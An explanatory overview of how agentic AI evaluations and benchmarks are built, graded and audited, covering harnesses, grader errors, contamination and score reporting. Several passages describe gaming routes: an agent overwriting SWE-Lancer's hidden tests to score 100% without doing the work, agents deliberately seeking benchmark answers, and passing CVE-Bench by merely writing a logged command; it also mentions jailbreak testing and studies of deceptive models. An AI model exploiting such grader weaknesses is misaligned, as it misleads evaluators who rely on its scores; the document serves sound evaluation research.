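# Agentic AI evaluations and the policy frameworks built around them

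## What an AI agent is and how one is tested

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, taking an action, observing the result and acting again. In an agentic AI evaluation, the evaluator gives the agent a task, some tools and an environment to use them in, lets it work through many steps, and then judges what it achieved and how it behaved along the way. Developers run these tests to improve their products and to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Governments run them to find out what the newest models can do, and some laws now require companies to run them.

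Earlier tests of language models mostly resembled school exams, with a list of questions and a known answer to each. An exam like that is a poor test of a system that edits files, runs programs and sends messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, points out that a chatbot often causes harm through a person who acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

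### The parts of an agent, and of a test

The model is usually a large language model, a program that developers train on huge quantities of text and that produces text in reply to text. By itself, it cannot open a file or visit a website. The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary software that lets the model do these things through tools, which are functions such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness gives the model a description of the available tools. When the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text the model will read next, and calls the model again. The harness also manages the model's memory, since a long job can involve more text than the model can take in at once.

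The environment is whatever the tools can reach, which may be a computer system, a website, a network, or a simulation of one of these. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. The grader is the rule, program, person or second AI model that decides whether the run succeeded.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, stresses that a test of an agent always measures the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the software that starts the runs, records them and adds up the grades. "Harness" on its own usually means the agent's harness.

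### One run, from prompt to grade

In one coding task from Anthropic's guide, for example, the agent has to fix a login system that lets in people who leave the password field empty.

In one possible run, the evaluator loads a copy of the faulty code onto an isolated computer, called a "sandbox", and writes a prompt that contains the bug report and any rules, such as a ban on using the internet. The harness sends the model the prompt and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running tests. The model replies with a request to read the login code. The harness fetches the file and calls the model again, and the model replies with an edit that makes the program reject empty passwords. The model then requests a run of the project's tests. One fails because the edit also locks out customers who have no password because they sign in through another company's service. The model produces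 a narrower edit, the tests pass, and the model replies that the job is done.

That reply doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the login case, the evaluation software then runs tests that the agent never saw. One tries to log in with an empty password, and another with no password value. The software also reruns the project's older tests to check that nothing else broke. If any test fails, the run fails. Evaluators hide these tests because an agent that could read them could write code that passed the tests and did nothing else. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of tasks of this type, requires agents to fix real past faults in open-source software, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for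 AI Standards and Innovation.

An evaluator can add further graders. In Anthropic's sketch, a second model scores the quality of the code, a program scans it for security flaws, and other checks confirm that the system's log recorded the blocked login and that the agent read and edited files and ran the tests. Anthropic adds that most coding evaluations use only hidden tests and a quality score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) uses "task validity" for whether a task requires the skill being tested, and "outcome validity" for whether the graders pass only genuine fixes.

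A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat the task and call each attempt a trial. They also keep a record of each trial, called a trajectory. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends using software to search these records for faults in the measurement, especially when long tasks produce long records.

### Why there is no agreed meaning of "agentic"

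The loop described above is a working definition that many researchers would dispute. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. A definition from 2024 requires a language model that plans and acts over several rounds. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets the 1995 definition but not the 2024 one. A definition by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI doesn't require sensors or a language model, but does require actions that keep contributing to a goal over a long period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

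The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the terms differently. Its blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for systems of several coordinated agents that share out work over extended periods, and calls the simpler kind an "AI agent". By that definition, the bug-fixing system is an AI agent but not agentic AI, although most evaluators would call the test of it an agentic evaluation. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, require only that the model use tools in a feedback loop of many turns to solve a complex problem.

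Commercial interest also influences how agentic AI is defined. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) contrasts the research definitions with one from NVIDIA, a chip maker that sells into the market for agents. NVIDIA defines agentic AI as AI that perceives, reasons, acts and learns with the help of a language model. This definition includes little about how hard the environment is or how independently the system works.

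In October 2025, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank), Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, brought together more than 40 people from government, universities, civil society and industry to discuss how to evaluate AI agents. In their April 2026 report on the workshop, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues found no consensus on what an agent is. Some definitions are based on tool use and others on the capacity to perceive, plan and act. Others require continual learning, which would exclude an agent whose model stays fixed after training.

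In their report, Tabassi and colleagues prefer to treat agency as a spectrum, with dimensions that include autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness. Their main reason is that calling a system "agentic" doesn't change what it can do, and arguing over the label takes time away from more useful questions about the functions the system performs, the weaknesses it introduces and the effects of deploying it. They also warn that a definition based on today's technology would tie rules and tests to an idea that may soon be out of date.

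Treating autonomy as a spectrum helps with both testing and regulation. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale that places the human user in one of five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A programmer who directs every change to the login code is an operator, while one who reads a log in the morning of what the agent repaired overnight is an observer. Tests of the second arrangement have to cover far more, including what the agent does when something goes wrong and no one is watching. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, a single regulatory standard would burden some systems needlessly and leave dangerous gaps around others.

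Anyone who compiles a list or writes a rule still needs a cut-off on this spectrum. Staufer and colleagues declined to choose among the definitions, but they had to set criteria for entry to their index. A system must reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and cope with vague instructions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes a set of minimum requirements followed by a scale on five dimensions. That seems the most workable arrangement for testing, because an evaluator needs to know first that the system acts in a loop, and then how far it goes without a person.

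### From single answers to conduct

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a typical test of single answers. The model reads a word problem and gives a number, and a program checks whether it matches the correct answer. A mistake on one problem does not affect the next. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluating an agent requires asking whether it behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

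One reason is that state carries over from one step to the next. If the agent deletes a file at its fifth step, the file is still missing at the fortieth, and what it read early on affects what it does later. El Filali and Bedar count the tools, the arrangement of the files and the contents of temporary storage as part of the agent's input, so an evaluator who fails to reset the environment between trials gives the agent a different task the next time.

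Errors also compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, it will complete 20 steps without error about 82% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. This calculation is oversimplified, since real agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, as in the login example. But it explains why good performance on short tasks is weak evidence of good performance on long ones.

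A task can also have several correct solutions. A programmer could fix the login flaw in the web form or deeper in the code, and a grader that accepts only one of these fixes would fail a sound repair. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test as written when, asked to book a flight in a simulated airline, it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

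Grading only the result and ignoring the route can be too lenient. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and persuading, the other by threats. A grader that looks only at the discount would rate them equally. The evaluator has to decide which features of the route matter, check for those, and leave the agent free to choose the rest.

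NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that measure advanced AI, left agentic evaluations out of its document on good evaluation practice. The network notes that many of the same practices apply to them, but that agents raise further difficulties with reliability, scaffold design and sandbox set-up.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when the evaluator makes it try. A propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model hold against someone trying to get past them.

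Malicious code, an example from the textbook of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, can illustrate all of these. To test capability, the evaluator tells the agent to write a working attack on a machine in the sandbox and sees whether the attack succeeds. To test propensity, the evaluator assigns an ordinary programming job in which an attack would be a convenient shortcut, without mentioning the attack, and counts how often the agent takes it. To test the safeguards, a tester plays a hostile user and tries to "jailbreak" the system by wording requests so that it helps with an attack it should refuse. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, distinguishes general jailbreak attempts from tests of a single danger, such as whether the safeguards stop a model from helping to create new pathogens.

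Capability and propensity need different mathematical models. In the standard model of ability, more is always better. An agent with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), which approaches 1 as θ rises above b. A propensity such as caution, however, can be too high or too low for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious agent that takes the first option and a very reckless one that takes the third both miss the best bet. The paper develops a model of such propensities that includes a standard ability model as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds test items for this model, each with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single difficulty.

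In practice, a system's capabilities and tendencies are hard to separate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* observes that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low score might conclude that the system lacked the skill.

### What a score is evidence of

The vocabulary for judging a test comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four steps. A researcher starts with a phenomenon, such as skill at maintaining software, turns it into a task (repair these faults), chooses a metric (the share of repairs that pass hidden tests) and makes a claim (this agent can maintain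 software). Any of these steps can go wrong. For instance, if the model was trained on the same repairs, the metric partly reflects memory.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance in real use. An agent might be good at repairing faults, and the test might measure that ability well, but the agent could still perform poorly at a company where half the code is undocumented and the bug reports are wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also lists content validity, which is whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to measure.

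Construct validity is hardest to establish for behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they can distinguish the behaviour they name from similar ones, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent that falsely reports a successful repair could be doing either, and the two call for different remedies.

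"Success" may mean several things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action. A customer-service agent might pay a refund that the customer was owed, but skip the identity check and act on a case it should have passed to a person. Two graders who checked only whether the money arrived could agree on every such run, which would make them reliable, but they would miss the other two problems.

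Predictive validity matters most for policy, because a decision to release a model is about what will happen outside the laboratory. Tabassi and colleagues say that if benchmark scores do not reliably predict the behaviour of deployed agents, the evidence for certifying them remains an open problem. They recommend controlled pilots, monitored trials with real users and continued observation after release.

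### Who runs the tests

Several kinds of organisation run agentic evaluations, with differing degrees of independence from the companies that build the models.

- Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models during development and before release.
- METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, builds long tasks for agents, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, records that the British and American government institutes used some of them to test models before release.
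- Apollo Research, based in London, concentrates on deceptive behaviour, including cases in which a model conceals what it is doing.
- The UK AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, designs and runs evaluations to give governments an empirical picture of the risks, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains.
- CAISI, which sits within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests general ability, cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that bear on national security, and the resistance of agents to attack, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

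## How tasks and scoring rules are built, and how they fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, so different developers can run the same test and compare results. Making one for agents involves choosing the tasks, building the environment, writing a reference solution and a grader, and then checking all of it. A mistake at any stage can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

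### Building the tasks

Each SWE-bench task is based on a bug that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and that the tests that came with the fix determine whether the agent's solution passes. Building tasks this way takes little work, and the bugs are real. But the programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others.

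XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after studying tutorials and trying out the software. The lab also interviewed professionals, which produced good tasks but cost too much to do on a large scale. Its questionnaires produced few usable tasks. An AI model generated proposals quickly, but they tended to string unrelated steps together and overlook other valid solutions.

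The environment has to stay the same for every agent. The first OSWorld used live websites, and its graders looked for particular elements on the page. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section broke when the sites changed their layouts, and estimated that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. Thirteen tasks out of 46 is 28%, so the estimate holds only if the agent would have passed all 13. OSWorld 2.0 avoids the problem by running its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. Evaluators can then change the environment on purpose, for instance by delivering an email halfway through a task that alters what the agent should do.

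Some tasks also need a person to answer the agent's questions, and an AI model usually plays that part. *Measurement Without Validity* (Seshadri et al.) compared simulated customers with real people in four countries on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

A reference solution proves that a task is possible and gives the grader at least one answer it must accept. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task in the first OSWorld asks for the computer's battery level, although the benchmark's virtual machine has no battery. Running a scripted reference solution would have exposed this.

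XLANG Lab's grader compares the computer's final state with a list of checkpoints, on average about 27 per task. Ordinary programs do most of the checking. An AI model judges things like whether an email suits its context by answering yes-or-no questions, and its answers account for 11.53% of the total score.

The lab then checks the task and the grader together. A coding agent writes tests of the grader, two people complete the task from start to finish, and several leading agents attempt it. The lab looks for cases where the grader passes bad work or fails good work. For example, a grader that checks only the waypoints of a walking route would also pass a driving route, and one that requires a certain format might fail a good document.

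### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned this kind of advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on their own experience, earlier reports of faults, and 17 agentic benchmarks, most of which leading developers used between January 2024 and March 2025.

The checklist defines task validity to mean that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, which rules out both shortcuts and impossible tasks. Outcome validity means that the agent passes if and only if it completed the task.

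Ten items cover task validity, including whether the evaluator clears leftovers between runs, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach, and investigates odd results, such as an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. The items on outcome validity depend on the type of grader. Thirteen more items cover reporting. Developers should publish the tasks and evaluation software, guard against leaks, state which ability they are measuring, estimate the effect of known flaws, give confidence intervals, and report the scores of human experts and trivial agents alongside those of the agents being tested.

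Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, reported any measure of statistical significance. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, reported a result for something that could count as a trivial agent, a search engine.

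The project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, converts the points into marks out of 100, from 94.1 for MLE-bench to 44.6 for KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips. Because every item counts equally, a benchmark can get a high mark despite a serious flaw. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, gets 80 for task validity, but its hidden tests sat in an archive that the agent could overwrite without the password. The agent could therefore replace them with tests that always pass and score 100% without doing the work.

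When a flaw is impractical to remove, the checklist calls for an estimate of its effect. Zhu and colleagues give an example based on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. If a share e of the reference answers is wrong and the agent's measured success rate is p, they estimate the true rate as e + (1 − 2e)p. With their error rate of 11.65%, a measured 80% becomes about 73%. The formula assumes that every verdict based on a wrong reference answer is itself wrong. An agent that failed such an item is therefore counted as correct, even though it may have given a different wrong answer.

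### What went wrong in τ-bench, WebArena and CVE-Bench

In τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the airline's policy and refuse. The grader compares the airline's database at the end of the run with the correct final state, which for a refusal is the same as the starting state. Some tasks also require certain words in the reply, but these refusal tasks do not. An agent that stops immediately, without reading anything or answering the customer, therefore passes.

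Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so an agent that does nothing gets those scores. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. An agent that replies to every request by printing the whole database scores slightly higher than the one that does nothing, at 40% and 9.6%, because it also passes tasks where the grader only searches the reply for a piece of text.

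Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, which is accurate for the idle agent but not for real ones. A real agent can fail the impossible requests by granting a refund it should have refused, so these tasks measure restraint, but they can't distinguish an agent that understood the policy from one that never looked at it. The paper's introduction classifies the fault as a failure of task validity, while the website gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Either label is defensible. A grader that also required the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal would remove most of the problem.

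The error in WebArena, which tests agents on copies of ordinary websites, is much smaller. The paper's detailed findings put the overestimate at 1.4% to 5.2%, though its introduction gives only the familiar upper figure. One cause is a scoring rule that searches the reply for the expected text and ignores everything else. Another is an AI judge that accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". The judge also passed an agent that added a 45-minute walk to an 8-minute drive, although the correct total was 63 minutes. According to the paper's main text, WebArena did not validate this judge's accuracy, but according to the item-by-item assessment, it did.

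CVE-Bench asks agents to break into websites with known security holes. In one type of attack, the intruder sends the database a command to pause if a guess is correct, then uses the response time to tell whether it was. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, whether or not it ran. This raised measured performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent must make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server directly. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%. The paper's headline claim is that the checklist cut the overestimate by 33% "in absolute terms", meaning percentage points. This figure matches the first correction after rounding and seems to leave out the second.

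### How different graders go wrong

Every type of grader can pass bad work and fail good work, but the typical mistakes differ.

| Grader | How it passes bad work | How it fails good work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (small programs that check the code) | The tests miss a case. One faulty repair passed because the test covered only one pattern of missing data. | The tests demand a name or feature that the prompt never mentioned. |
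| State checks | The right final state can come about without the work, as in τ-bench. | A different final state would have been just as good. |
| String matching | "Paris is not the capital" contains "Paris". | The agent gives the right answer in other words. |
| AI judges | The judge misses an error, such as a wrong sum. | The judge marks down harmless differences in format. |
| Human experts | Experts apply different standards when the criterion is vague. | The same disagreement can sink a good answer. |

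Dong and colleagues measured how often agents are wrongly marked as failing, using 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed the full trajectories of all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. In 16 runs the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong, and in another 7 the task was broken. Together these are 15.3% of the recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

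The errors varied by grader. WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable work in 5 of 23 runs, and the original OSWorld's state checks did so in 8 of 57, usually because the agent had found another valid solution. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, whose grader checks specific records in a business database, although a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of one in ten. AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, had no grader errors, but 5 of 23 tasks were broken, for reasons such as defunct search engines and pages that block robots.

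The study sampled only recorded failures, so it could not find attempts wrongly scored as passes. WebArena evidently has scoring errors in both directions, and nobody has measured whether they cancel out.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. The set became the standard measure of coding ability, and OpenAI used such measures in its framework for judging dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations in the models explained the remaining failures.

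Its auditors reviewed the 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were not in the prompt. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the prompt had not requested. One prompt described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the programmers' original change had fixed three, and the tests checked all of them.

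The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models were failing. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

OpenAI's audit looked at correct repairs that the tests rejected. *UTBoost* (2025) had already examined the opposite error, adding tests to catch incorrect repairs that had passed. It found 169 of them among the agents' submissions to SWE-bench Verified and 176 among those to SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. Correcting the scores changed 24.4% of the rankings on Verified and 40.9% on Lite. The top two agents on Verified fell from 55% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

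In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had marked, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

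OpenAI found some familiar faults, such as tests that were too strict and prompts that left out requirements. It also found misleading prompts and tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. The two reviews differed most over thin tests, which were the engineers' most common verdict on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Thin tests may help explain how the best model scored 80.3%, since no model could have scored much above 70% if all the broken tasks had rejected correct work.

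Both audits come from a company whose models compete on these benchmarks, but outside evidence supports the audit of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when the model has already seen its tasks or answers. SWE-bench is especially prone to this because its bugs, fixes and discussions are all public, and developers train models on public code.

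OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" setting that the prompt did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem in the set for up to 15 turns. All three had memorised some of the material. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. These examples don't show how much memorisation raised each model's score.

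Contamination can also happen during the test. An agent with web access may come across the benchmark's answers while looking for something else. Dong and colleagues recommend blocking outside access where the task doesn't need it. For tasks on the live web, where searching is part of the skill, they recommend dating both the tasks and the answers. When a company tests agents on its own systems, records of old evaluations may also end up in the training data. Some agents search for the answers deliberately, which is a separate problem.

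Developers can keep some tasks private, write new ones regularly, or put a "canary string" in the files, a distinctive piece of text that lets others filter them out of training data. But keeping tasks secret makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, and they found many of those described above because they could read the tasks and the graders. The checklist calls for both openness and a private set of tasks, which is probably the best compromise available.

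### Full completion and partial credit

On OSWorld 2.0, the strongest agent in XLANG Lab's tests, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full. Its score on the same test was 54.8% when it also received partial credit for the checkpoints it reached.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes another agent tested on the benchmark, defines the two scores. Each task receives a grade between 0 and 1. "Binary accuracy" counts only the tasks with a grade of exactly 1, and "partial accuracy" is the average grade over all 108 tasks. The Claude agent therefore averaged about 0.43 on the tasks it did not finish.

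No fixed rule converts between partial scores and full-completion rates. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score will be 95%, but it will complete the whole task only about 25% of the time. In practice the checkpoints aren't independent, and the relation depends on how an agent's mistakes are spread across tasks. XLANG Lab found that full completion fell almost to zero on the longest tasks while partial scores stayed high.

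The choice of score can reverse a ranking. According to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a family of computer-use agents, the largest version completed 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than the Claude agent, but its partial score of 53.3% was lower than the Claude agent's. The difference in full completion is less than one task out of 108, so neither agent is clearly better, but each developer could truthfully claim first place by citing the score on which its agent leads.

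Partial credit helps researchers distinguish an agent that made no progress from one that missed only the last step. Full completion is usually closer to what an employer cares about, since an expense claim isn't paid until someone submits it. A reader who compared the partial-credit score of 54.8% with the same model's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which uses older and much shorter tasks, would badly underestimate the drop.

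### Do the judges agree?

When grading requires judgement, one test of a grader's quality is whether a second grader would reach the same verdict. The raw rate of agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of runs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% is only slightly better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

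*Measurement Without Validity*, by William Caban of the software company Red Hat, argues that evaluators of agents rarely report such figures. Of the 55 papers he surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He also estimates that about 80% used an unsuitable measure, reported it incompletely or had none. This estimate is much weaker, because when three AI models repeated his coding, his and their results ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, and agreement among the four was below the minimum Caban recommends for exploratory work. He also chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so they don't represent the field.

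The missing figures matter more for some graders in the survey than for others. A unit test or a database check always gives the same verdict on the same final state, and Caban accepts that agreement between raters is undefined for such a grader. It is more useful to check whether the grader's rule is right by examining its verdicts, as the audits of SWE-bench and OSWorld did.

Caban's criticism is strongest when applied to AI judges. In one study he cites, a single AI judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.567 and a panel of three at 0.432, while two people agreed with each other at 0.835. Substring matching reached 0.049. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two AI reviewers disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of 150 runs, and people had to resolve the disagreements. Human experts can be unreliable too. In another study Caban cites, three psychiatrists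 who rated AI replies about mental health agreed less often than chance would predict. Caban recommends using judges from at least two developers, because models tend to score work from their own model family higher. The test in *LongHorizon-Harness*, however, used one model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the parts of the score that need one.

Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judges to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole test. With values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. He calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and its inputs are unreliable. For SWE-bench Verified, he uses a task validity of 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the rankings, but that figure is for SWE-bench Lite. Zhu and colleagues swapped the Lite and Verified figures in an appendix. *UTBoost* gives 24.4% for Verified, which would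 make the task validity about 0.76. Both percentages measure how many agents changed rank, not how many tasks are faulty.

Caban says that a score with an unchecked judge can still be informative. The evidence from SWE-bench supports him on large differences. Stricter tests erased a 0.8-point lead at the top of the Verified ranking, but they lowered the leader's score by only 1.4 points, so a ten-point lead would probably have survived. Decisions that depend on an agent reaching a fixed score are harder to defend, because a grading error can push the agent past that score. For scores that decide whether a developer may release a system, Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 on a closely related scale. In the study he cites, the two human raters would meet that standard, but none of the automated graders would.

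## How the agent's setup and repeated runs change the score

Even with sound tasks and a fair grader, one model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. The harness, the instructions, the time or money the agent may spend, and chance all affect the result. A score therefore measures a model together with its setup, and a single run gives only a rough estimate.

### One model, two harnesses

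ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. The organisation behind the benchmark published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day the model launched in September 2026.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came from its Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features the developer built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

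The two headline scores also came from runs with different reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
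| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The choice of reasoning effort moved the score by 45 percentage points on the Standard harness but by about 3 on the other. An evaluator who had used only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much reasoning effort matters in general.

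OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the likely cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and once the history passed 175,000 characters it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, eventually without the earliest part of the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same explanation.

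ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter circulated widely next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had also mistakenly mixed the two. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

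Testing every model with the same harness can still favor some models over others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with two web-browsing harnesses. Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other, so the choice of a single harness for all of them would have influenced the ranking. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

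### Elicitation and false comfort

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, extra training or a larger budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes this competence from performance, its successful display. A test can only measure performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with one harness and 38.3% with another, so the first score missed much of what the model could do.

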